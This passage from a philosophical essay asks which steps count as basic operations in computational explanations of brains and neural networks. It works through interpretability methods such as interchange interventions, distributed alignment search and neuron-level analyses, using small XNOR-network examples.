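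This explanation needs basic operations to determine what we are counting, not to define an intervention. The interventionist can point out that we can also use the theorem to answer what-if questions. With four items, for example, there would be only 24 orders, and the lower limit would be five comparisons. But the theorem applies to every program that sorts by comparison, including programs nobody has written. To explain why one program made seven comparisons on a particular list, we would have to go through its run and ask how it would have continued if a comparison had come out differently.

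### Naming the function

Explanations of how the brain works can also leave out the steps. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, defends explanations that specify the mathematical function a system computes and show how computing it gives the system some ability in its normal environment.

One of Egan's examples is the control of eye movements. People can hold their eyes still in almost any position for 20 seconds or more, even in darkness, so the brain must keep some record of where the eyes are pointing. The signals that move the eyes are brief pulses that indicate velocity. According to a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem adds up these pulses, counting movements in one direction as positive and in the other as negative. If one pulse moves the eyes 10 degrees right and the next moves them 4 degrees left,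 the total is 6 degrees right. In mathematical terms, the network integrates velocity to obtain position.

Egan uses this example against the mechanist David Kaplan, who requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components of the mechanism. In Seung's model, the whole network settles into one of a continuous range of stable states, and each state corresponds to a position of the eyes. No cell or group of cells within the network represents that position. A network is not a component of itself, so the model does not meet Kaplan's requirement, although it seems to explain how people keep their eyes still.

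Mechanists may object that naming a function only describes what a system does. Egan replies that planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without computing them, whereas the hypothesis is that the brain keeps the eyes still by computing an integral. The function also provides a standard of correctness. If a drunk person reaches too far for a cup, we can say that the brain miscalculated the distance, but a purely physical description of the neurons contains no notion of a mistake. The reply about planets is weakened by the fact that the difference between computing an integral and merely behaving as if one did must lie in something inside the system. Egan agrees that a complete explanation must also identify the algorithm and the neural hardware.

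An interventionist can treat the named function as a causal model with inputs and an output. If the second pulse had moved the eyes by 3 degrees instead of 4, they would have ended up 7 degrees to the right. We can work this out without knowing how the network adds, because we are changing only an input. Calling the whole integration a single basic operation would just mean that we have chosen not to look inside it.

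We need to know more if we want to change the total between two pulses. The network might store a running total and update it after each pulse, as in Seung's model. Another system might store every pulse separately and add them up whenever it needs the position. Both would compute the same function, but only the first has a running total that we could change from 10 to 12 before the next pulse arrives. Changing the network's total would mean changing the activity of many cells together. Whether that counts as one change depends on whether we treat updating the total as one of the network's steps.

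### Why the brain would compute something

Chirimuuta draws attention to explanations of why a neuron computes something, as opposed to how. Some cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to a bar at a particular angle. If a cell prefers vertical bars, its response to one becomes weaker when a horizontal bar is placed over it. In 1992, the neuroscientist David Heeger accounted for this with a model called divisive normalisation. In simplified form, the model is

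response = E / (s + total),

where E is the cell's own stimulation, s is a constant and the total is the stimulation of all the cells in the area, including this one. Suppose that s is 10 and that a vertical bar stimulates only this cell, by 10. The response is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. If a horizontal bar adds 20 to the stimulation of other cells, the response falls to 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

Researchers have found the same pattern in the retina, in hearing and in the sense of smell of invertebrates, though different biological mechanisms produce it. Chirimuuta therefore looks to what normalisation achieves to explain why it is so common. Neighbouring points in natural images tend to look alike, so cells that ignored each other would often transmit the same information. Normalisation makes their responses more independent, so that together they can transmit more. This is an efficient-coding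 explanation, which explains a feature of the nervous system by showing that it is an efficient way to represent information.

Bucher and Brandenburger (2022) proved in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments* that when there is little noise, normalisation is efficient if and only if the signals from the environment follow a Pareto distribution. Extreme values are much more common in a Pareto distribution than in a bell curve. We can use their theorem to answer a what-if question, because it implies that normalisation would not be efficient if the signals followed a different distribution.

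Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation is causal. Chirimuuta at first held that efficient-coding explanations can be causal in Woodward's sense, because changing what an animal sees can change how its neurons respond. In *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta argues that some of them closely resemble non-causal explanations in physics and biology. On this view, a mathematical principle can make a difference to what neurons do even though nobody could change the principle, so we would have to ask what would happen if mathematics were different. *Varieties of Difference-Makers* raises the problem that these explanations also contain ordinary variables, which could have had other values without any change in mathematics. It responds by counting the relations between these variables as non-causal too, because they presuppose the mathematical principle.

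More simply, the interventionist can separate the two parts of the explanation. The first is the mathematical fact that normalisation suits some environments and not others. The second is the causal claim that evolution, development or short-term adaptation has fitted the neurons to their environment, and we can test part of this claim by changing what an animal sees. Neither part requires us to know the steps by which a cell divides one quantity by another.

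Those steps matter when someone asks how the cell performs the division. One proposal was that neighbouring cells inhibit it through the chemical GABA. When experimenters blocked GABA in the visual cortex, the horizontal bar still weakened the response. This result counted against the proposed mechanism but not against the equation, which does not specify how the division is done.

### Do we need to know what a computer is?

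Richmond makes the most general challenge in *How Computation Explains*, arguing that computational explanations of the brain do not depend on any theory of what makes something a computer. Scientists have used fluid dynamics to study traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid. Hospital teams that transfer patients from surgery to intensive care have copied the way Formula 1 crews work, and nobody needs a theory of racing cars to understand why this helps. Richmond thinks neuroscientists borrow ideas from computer science in the same way, to describe the brain's causal structure and to find useful questions about it, such as how many steps a process takes. In *Deflating Physical Computation*, Amin similarly argues that computational models of the brain explain its behaviour by identifying what makes a difference to it, whether or not the brain literally computes.

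Richmond also argues that we do not need a definition of "computer" to reject a model on which Putnam's rock adds 5 and 7, since scientists never accept a model merely because some mapping exists. They already know a good deal about which features of a system affect its behaviour. For example, a neuroscientist may explain memory by the strengths of the connections between neurons only if those strengths have the right effects on memory. This seems right about the rock, but it helps less with the two versions of the XNOR circuit, because both sets of variables describe the same causal structure and existing knowledge may not favour either.

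The thesis about basic operations can still be true even if Richmond is right, because it does not depend on what we call a computer. Richmond defends process models, which describe how a system produces its behaviour. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell observed that we do not understand a magic trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat. But a process has steps, and a process model can describe those steps incorrectly.

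One of Richmond's own examples shows this. Researchers describe certain cells in the retina as computing aL − bM, where L and M are the responses of two types of cone cell, and a and b are fixed weights. Suppose a is 2, b is 1, L is 10 and M is 6. The retina might double L to get 20, then subtract M to get 14. Or it might halve M to get 3, subtract this from L to get 7, then double the result to get 14. If something reduced the result of the subtraction by 1, the output would be 13 in the first case and 12 in the second. To say what would have happened, we have to know which operations the retina performs, even if we never decide whether it is a computer.

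The thesis therefore covers explanations of how a system gets from an input to an output through intermediate steps. Curtis-Trudel contrasts limitative explanations with explanations of this kind, which cite the program a machine is running and assume a set of primitive operations. We can often explain why a problem is unsolvable, which function a system computes or why that function is useful without specifying these operations. But none of those explanations identifies the algorithm, since systems that run different algorithms can have the same limits, compute the same function and benefit from it in the same way.

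## Candidate basic operations in a neural network

Researchers with a copy of a neural network know its weights exactly and can compute its output for any input, follow every step of the arithmetic and change any number inside it, yet they do not understand how it solves its task. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see this as a paradox.

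One way to explain why a language model wrote "Paris" is to list every multiplication and addition it performed. The list is complete, and we can use it to work out what would have happened if any number had been different. But a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so the list is too long for anyone to learn anything from it.

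Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the network's own. The list of multiplications is perfectly faithful in this sense. But they also hold that good explanations compress, using regularities to describe and predict a lot of behaviour briefly, and the list doesn't do this. To compress it, we have to treat many multiplications as one step, and there are many ways to group them.

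### A network with thirteen activations

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the XNOR circuit. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, two hidden layers of four units (also called neurons) each, and one output unit. In the first hidden layer, two units compute ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1). Their sum, p, is 0 when A1 and A2 match and 1 when they differ. The other two units do the same for A3 and A4, with sum q. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and applies ReLU. An output of 0 means that the circuit's output, C, is 1, and any output above 0 means that C is 0.

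| | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Input (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum at the output unit | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| Output after ReLU | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Both answers are correct. The last two weights must be −0.99, not +0.99, because with plus signs the second input would give 1.98 and C would wrongly be 0.

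The smallest candidate for a basic operation is a single multiplication, and this network performs 36 of them. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the second neuron adds −1 × A1 to 1 × A2 and gets 0. If the first product had been 0 instead of −1, the neuron's activation would have been 1, and C would have changed from 0 to 1. The first neuron adds 1 × A1 to −1 × A2. If its first product had been 0, the sum would have been −1, ReLU would have turned this into 0, and C would have stayed the same. Both of these counterfactual claims are definite and true, but neither shows that the two neurons together compare A1 with A2.

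To find out whether some part of a network corresponds to B1, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the base, but give that part the activations it has on another input, called the source. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0, 1). On the source, the first two neurons have activations 1 and 0. If we put these values into the base run, p and q are both 1, and C changes from 0 to 1. The XNOR circuit also gives 1 if we run it on the base but give B1 the value it has on the source.

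Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the accuracy is 100 per cent if we pair B1 with the first two neurons, but only about 69 per cent if we pair it with the first neuron alone. For example, the first pair differs in the source (0, 1, 0, 1), but the first neuron's activation is 0, as it is on the base. Swapping it therefore changes nothing, although the algorithm predicts that C will change. B1 thus corresponds to two neurons, even though each has a simple function of its own. The first detects that A1 is greater than A2, and the second detects the reverse.

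Interchange interventions use only activations that some input produces, and no input makes the first two neurons both 1. If we force them both to 1 on the base (1, 1, 0, 1), their activations are equal, which normally means that the first pair matches, so C should be 0 according to the algorithm. But p is now 2, and C becomes 1. Geiger and colleagues therefore limit their claim that the network implements the circuit to activations that actually occur.

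The range of inputs also affects which neurons seem to matter. If every input is 0 or 1, we could remove the last two neurons of the second hidden layer without changing any answer. With other numbers, removing them can change the answer. For the inputs (3, 2, 5, 3), p is 1 and q is 2, and C should be 1 because both pairs differ. The complete network gets this right, but without those two neurons the output would be 1 and C would be 0. Someone who tested only 0s and 1s might leave a necessary step out of the explanation.

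### Rotating the activations

Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. It may spread one of the algorithm's variables over many neurons, and the same neurons may also carry other variables. The AND circuit with tilted axes, described earlier, is a simple example. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with two hidden neurons. The neurons' activations are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). The network outputs 1 if the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

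Suppose we think the first neuron stores the first input. To test this, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap in the first neuron's activation from the source. The activations then sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers 0. But an AND circuit would answer 1 if its first input changed from 0 to 1. The swap works if we first rotate the activations by 20 degrees. The base activations then become 0 and 1, and the source activations become 1 and 1. We replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives 1 and 1, and rotate back to 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, so the network answers 1.

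In this example we know the right rotation in advance. For a trained network, Geiger and colleagues find one by a method they call distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm to test and a layer of the network. Decide how many dimensions of the rotated activations to set aside for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the activations from both runs.
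4. Replace the base coordinates set aside for one variable with the source coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
5. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the two outputs agree better, and repeat with other inputs.

The network's weights stay the same, and only the rotation changes. A rotation is also a mild kind of translation, because it mixes the activations only by multiplying and adding them and preserves all distances between them.

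Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three-layer networks trained on the XNOR circuit's task, which is to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. They represented each object by a random list of numbers. The networks made no errors, even on objects that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues then compared three algorithms that compute the same function. The first makes both comparisons and then compares the results. The second stores only the first comparison and does everything else in the final step. The third stores only which object came first.

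They searched for each algorithm's variables both by rotation and among the neurons. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracies for the first hidden layer, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the algorithm stores | Rotation | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| The first comparison | 99% | 64% | 60% |
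| The first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

So the networks behave as though they compare the pairs, but the comparisons correspond to rotated coordinates, not to any group of neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried. They searched only groups of neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. A complete search would have been possible for one of the networks, which had 16 neurons in each layer, because there are only 12,870 ways to assign 8 of them to the first comparison and 8 to the second. Still, the gap between 73 and 100 per cent is large, and the 73 per cent comes from the neurons that best match the successful rotation.

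The algorithm that stores only the first comparison describes the same procedure as the one that stores both, with one intermediate step left out, so its high accuracy is consistent with the result for both. Geiger and colleagues also searched the coordinates that store the first comparison for a separate record of the first object. Accuracy in that test was about 51 per cent, so the network seems to store whether the objects match without storing which objects they are.

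Geiger and colleagues got a different result from BERT, an early language model that they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses such relations, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not imply that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm therefore has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence (such as "taxi") implies its counterpart in the second ("car"), and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. A rotation of the ninth layer matched both variables with 100 per cent accuracy. But the researchers could divide the coordinates that matched the word relation almost perfectly into separate records of the two words.

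So at that layer, BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" but had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words together has the same effect on the output as swapping the relation, so the test could not distinguish a stored pair of words from a stored relation. The difference matters for identifying which operations BERT performs, because someone could change one word without the other, and the proposed algorithm has no variable for that.

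A successful rotation could also be an artifact of the search. Geiger and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks, which solved the task no better than chance. The rotations found in small networks were no more accurate than chance, but accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A large enough layer contains so many random combinations of activations that some happen to affect the output in the desired way.

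In the original method, researchers also have to choose the number of dimensions for each variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number together with the rotation. This makes the method practical for larger networks, but researchers still have to propose the algorithm.

### When a direction has several effects

Each rotated coordinate measures how far the activations extend in a certain direction. Many researchers think that language models represent concepts as directions. On this view, moving the activations further in one direction might make the text more negative, and adding two directions combines their effects. These researchers often intervene by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, which they call steering.

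Steering adds a vector to a network's activations, so applying the same vector twice adds double the amount, whereas setting a variable a second time replaces the first value. Distributed alignment search works like setting a variable because it replaces a coordinate's value.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a more serious problem. Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how much of it we add. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. So even if we know what a direction does at one strength, we cannot assume it will have the same kind of effect at another strength or when we combine it with another direction.

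One could object that Hewitt constructed these directions by optimisation, and that the model may never use them by itself. Hewitt replies that directions found by other common methods are no more natural, and challenges critics to define "natural". This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats all directions as concepts. But we do not need to know what a direction would do at every strength to explain why a model produced a particular output. Forcing the first two neurons in the XNOR network both to 1 also had an unexpected effect, but we could still explain the network's behaviour on the inputs it receives.

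A direction can therefore be a well-defined variable even if its values do not measure the amount of one thing. Naming a direction also does not explain how the network calculates its value or how the rest of the network uses it. In the experiments on pairs of objects, the rotation located the comparisons but did not explain how a layer of neurons makes them.

### Attention heads and layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have larger parts that researchers can identify without searching for them. A transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token. Each layer first passes information between tokens using several components called attention heads. It then processes each token separately in a block of neurons called an MLP. The attention heads and the MLP add their results to the residual stream.

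*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that early work on tracing such networks often intervened on large components such as attention heads. A researcher can replace a head's contribution with its contribution on another input, or with its average contribution. If the output changes, the head matters. But the contribution consists of many numbers, and the experiment changes them all together, so it does not show which of them mattered or how the head selected the tokens from which it took information.

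Whole layers are even less informative. If we give every neuron in one layer of the XNOR network its activation from the source, the network always produces the source's output. We would expect this under any algorithm that computes the right function. Layers also don't always correspond to an algorithm's steps. The first hidden layer makes two comparisons at once, while the final comparison takes both the second hidden layer and the output unit. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test of faithfulness, which compares an explanation with the network layer by layer. An explanation in terms of B1, B2 and C correctly describes how the network reaches its answer, but it doesn't describe the second hidden layer.

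### Learned features and the sum of 36 and 59

Many researchers train a second network to find better units than the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns many features, each with its own direction, and represents any set of activations as the sum of a few of them. A transcoder uses features to imitate what an MLP does to its input. If we replace all the MLPs with transcoders, we get a replacement model, whose features we can study as if they were the network's own units.

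To intervene on a feature, we make it stronger or weaker and change the activations in its direction by the same amount. But the features add up only approximately to the activations. Suppose two neurons have activations 1.0 and 0.6, but the features add up to 0.9 and 0.6. The missing 0.1 is an error term. Researchers can add it back so that the network produces its usual output, but they don't know what this part of the activation does. If we change a feature and leave the error term as it was, we assume that the error does not depend on the feature.

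In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a replacement model to trace how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the numbers lead to a sum of roughly 92. On the other, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, lead to a sum ending in 5. Together the two results give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

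The finding is a claim about basic operations because it treats looking up the last digit of 6 plus 9 as a single step. In the school method, we could prevent the carry, and the answer would be 85. The procedure that the researchers traced has no carry, but we could change the result of the lookup from 5 to 3. The answer should then be 93, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 3.

How far this explains the original model depends on what the replacement model leaves out. Part of the calculation could pass through the error terms. The researchers also held the attention patterns fixed, so their account does not explain how the model came to take information from the tokens for the two numbers. They can test a feature's effect by changing the original model's activations in that feature's direction. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has the effect they claim, but the original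 model might still calculate the feature's value by different steps from the transcoder's.

Features can also be chosen in more than one way. Arora and colleagues mention that learned features can split. For instance, a small collection might have one feature for addition, while a larger one has separate features for different sums. The number of steps in the explanation would then depend partly on how many features the researcher decided to learn.

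Anthropic's interpretability team has since put less emphasis on this kind of work. The team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components, but over the past year it has shifted towards research that can help with AI safety sooner and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Pieces of the weights

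The interventions on activations described so far affect a single run, while a change to a weight affects every run. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call weights the most natural global components of a network, because they describe how one unit directly affects another in every context. Single weights are as hard to learn from as single multiplications, but researchers can group them. In 2025, some began to use parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They try to find pieces such that the network needs only a few for any one input.

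We can do this by hand for the first layer of the XNOR network. One piece subtracts A2 from A1 and sends the result to the first neuron and its negative to the second. Another piece does the same with A3 and A4. Together they account for all the weights in that layer. If we remove the piece for A1 and A2, the first two neurons always have activation 0, so the network treats the first pair as a match. This makes no difference on the input (1, 1, 0, 1), because the pair does match, but it changes C from 1 to 0 on (1, 0, 0, 1). The network therefore needs only one piece for the first input and both for the second.

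This comes close to identifying a comparison as one operation, even though it involves two neurons and four weights. But the piece only subtracts, and the comparison also requires ReLU. Without ReLU, the two neurons' activations would cancel when p adds them. Removing the piece is also a more limited intervention than setting B1, because it can make the network treat two different inputs as a match but not two identical inputs as different.

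A language model's weights can also strongly connect two features that never occur together, because many features share the same residual stream. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference if they do nothing for the model's behaviour or make it worse. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. A list of the model's operations based on its weights alone would therefore include steps that the model never takes.

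### The dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to directions and learned features largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. If so, changing one neuron would affect several concepts at once.

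In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. Some ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost zero to at least 99 per cent. Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of these had one main job, and another 7 per cent had two related jobs.

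Cammarata thinks many neurons only appear to mix unrelated things because they acquire new uses gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is plausible, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret, since they depend on how closely two uses must be related to count as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figures as a rough guide.

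According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Older evidence also counts against treating neurons as the basic operations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, another early image-recognition network, with its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand.

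Part of the disagreement comes from looking at what activates a neuron instead of what the neuron does. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the study, which was done as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

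We can intervene by setting the neuron's activation to 0, which removes its support for "John" without changing the other neurons in its layer. But this may not change the answer. Shone and Dunlap find that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a model does not recall a fact with a single neuron.

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons a simple task requires. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is". They then estimated which neurons contributed most to this difference, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. With only about 200 neurons left unaltered, the difference was almost as large as before. When they replaced the activations of those 200 instead, it almost disappeared. Using learned features instead of neurons did not produce a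 smaller set, although researchers had introduced such features partly for that purpose.

Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many numbers when they used those that an MLP adds to the residual stream instead of the activations of its neurons. They suggest that this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, if the sums at two neurons are 1 and −1, ReLU gives 1 and 0. But if we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. We therefore cannot rotate the neurons freely and still describe the network as applying ReLU to one number at a time.

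An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately. This is the best reason for treating neurons as basic, because it comes from how the network works and not from the algorithm a researcher hopes to find. It does not apply to the residual stream, where components only add their contributions and no function acts on each number separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects language models to compress many concepts into the residual stream but not into their neurons. If that is right, the better units could be directions in the residual stream and neurons in the MLPs.

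Even then, a model may use too many neurons for a short explanation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of these groups for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to 0, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, which another AI model could use to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

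inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. An explanation that named all of them would be much shorter than a list of every multiplication, but still far too long to follow.

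These counts are for predicting any token, and a narrow task such as choosing between "is" and "are" needs far fewer. But a short list of neurons with clear jobs is still not an algorithm. We can state exactly what each neuron in the first layer of the XNOR network does, but comparing A1 with A2 takes two of them. Given only an accurate description of each of the eight hidden neurons, we would still have to work out that the first two together make this comparison.

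## The proof that unrestricted mappings let a network implement any algorithm

Describing a network's activations in terms of neurons, rotated directions or learned features limits which recodings researchers may use. Without any such limit, a recoding that fits the algorithm they are looking for almost always exists. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible recoding, they can match a network that solves a task to every algorithm for that task. Under such a match, every interchange intervention on the network has exactly the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

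### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations from which the rest of the network would produce that output.
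- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Large language models probably come close to meeting these conditions. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if numbers have unlimited precision. The hand-built XNOR network does not meet the conditions, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its first hidden layer keeps only the difference within each pair of input values, so the inputs (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) produce the same activations there.

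### A recoding that does all the work

It does apply to an even simpler network for the same task, with one hidden layer of two neurons. The first neuron's activation is the input read as a binary number, from 0 for (0, 0, 0, 0) to 15 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The second neuron's activation is always 0, and nothing depends on it. The rest of the network converts the first neuron's number into the right answer. For example, C is 1 if the number is 0, and 0 if the number is 1.

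Suppose we want to show that this network first computes B1, which records whether A1 and A2 match, and then computes C from B1, A3 and A4. We recode the hidden layer into two coordinates, one for B1 and one for everything else. For each of the sixteen inputs, we set both coordinates to the input read as a binary number, so (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes 13 and 13, and (1, 0, 0, 1) becomes 9 and 9. We can then read B1 from the first coordinate by looking up whether A1 and A2 match in that input.

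Now let (1, 1, 0, 1) be the base and (1, 0, 0, 1) the source, and swap in the source's first coordinate, which gives 9 and 13. No input produces that combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. According to the algorithm, B1 is now 0, A3 and A4 still differ, and C should be 1. We therefore choose activations that make C equal to 1, such as 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second.

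We can treat each of the 240 combinations of two different numbers in this way. To keep the recoding reversible, we give the second neuron a different activation for each combination. All 256 interchange interventions then succeed.

We can just as easily match the network to the rival circuit, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. A1 and A3 differ in the source, and A2 and A4 match in the base, so this time C should be 0 after the swap. We only have to change what 9 and 13 stand for.

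| The algorithm first compares | Activations that 9 and 13 stand for | C |
|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| A1 with A3 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The network is the same in both cases. We worked out what each algorithm predicts for every swap and wrote the answers into the recoding, which has 240 entries for swaps alone, although the network's whole input-output table has only sixteen rows.

The general proof follows the same plan, one layer at a time:

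1. Assign each of the algorithm's variables to one coordinate, and keep at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
2. Recode the activations that normally occur so that each coordinate, by itself, identifies all the activations in the layer. This is possible because there are only countably many sets of activations to identify, while a coordinate can be any real number.
3. Read each variable's value from its coordinate. The coordinate identifies the input, and the input determines everything the algorithm would compute.
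4. List the combinations of coordinates that only a swap can produce, and work out which output the algorithm predicts for each.
5. Let each combination stand for activations from which the rest of the network produces that output. There are always enough of these, because a small enough change in the activations does not change the answer.
6. Extend the recoding to all other activations so that it remains reversible.

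Sutter and colleagues call this a form of "extreme overfitting", because the recoding requires complete information about both the network and the algorithm.

### Can anyone find these recodings?

The theorem shows that a suitable recoding exists, but not that researchers could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one in networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were more than 99 per cent accurate. The researchers compared three ways of describing the activations: the original neurons, a rotation of the activation space, and a reversible neural network with up to ten layers, which can bend and stretch that space as well as rotate it. They fitted the recodings on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 others.

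For the algorithms that store comparisons, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with the most complex recodings, but fell sharply in the third layer with rotations. A researcher who used only rotations might take that drop as evidence of where the network stores its comparisons. The most complex recodings also matched untrained networks to the algorithm that makes both comparisons, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

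The recoding failed for the algorithm that stores only the first object. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, and did not exceed 55 per cent even on the examples used for fitting. When Sutter and colleagues fitted it to only 1,000 examples, it got more than 99 per cent of those right. They checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the recoding was probably not powerful enough to extract it. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. To recover the first object, a recoding would have to magnify very small differences.

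A further experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, and answers yes if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks so that swapping certain neurons had the effects predicted by the first algorithm, and trained others the same way for the second.

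With rotations or unaltered neurons, the algorithm that the researchers had trained into a network had perfect accuracy in the second layer. The other algorithm reached only about 75 per cent in networks trained on the first, and about 65 per cent in those trained on the second. With the reversible networks, both algorithms had perfect or almost perfect accuracy. This is the most worrying result, because researchers using the more powerful method could no longer detect a difference they had trained into the networks themselves.

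### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of small language models, on a task called indirect object identification. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the next sentence breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name.

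Of the four models, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet the reversible networks matched the algorithm perfectly in all four models when their weights were still random. Accuracy was lower for the two smallest models after training. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer recoding was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

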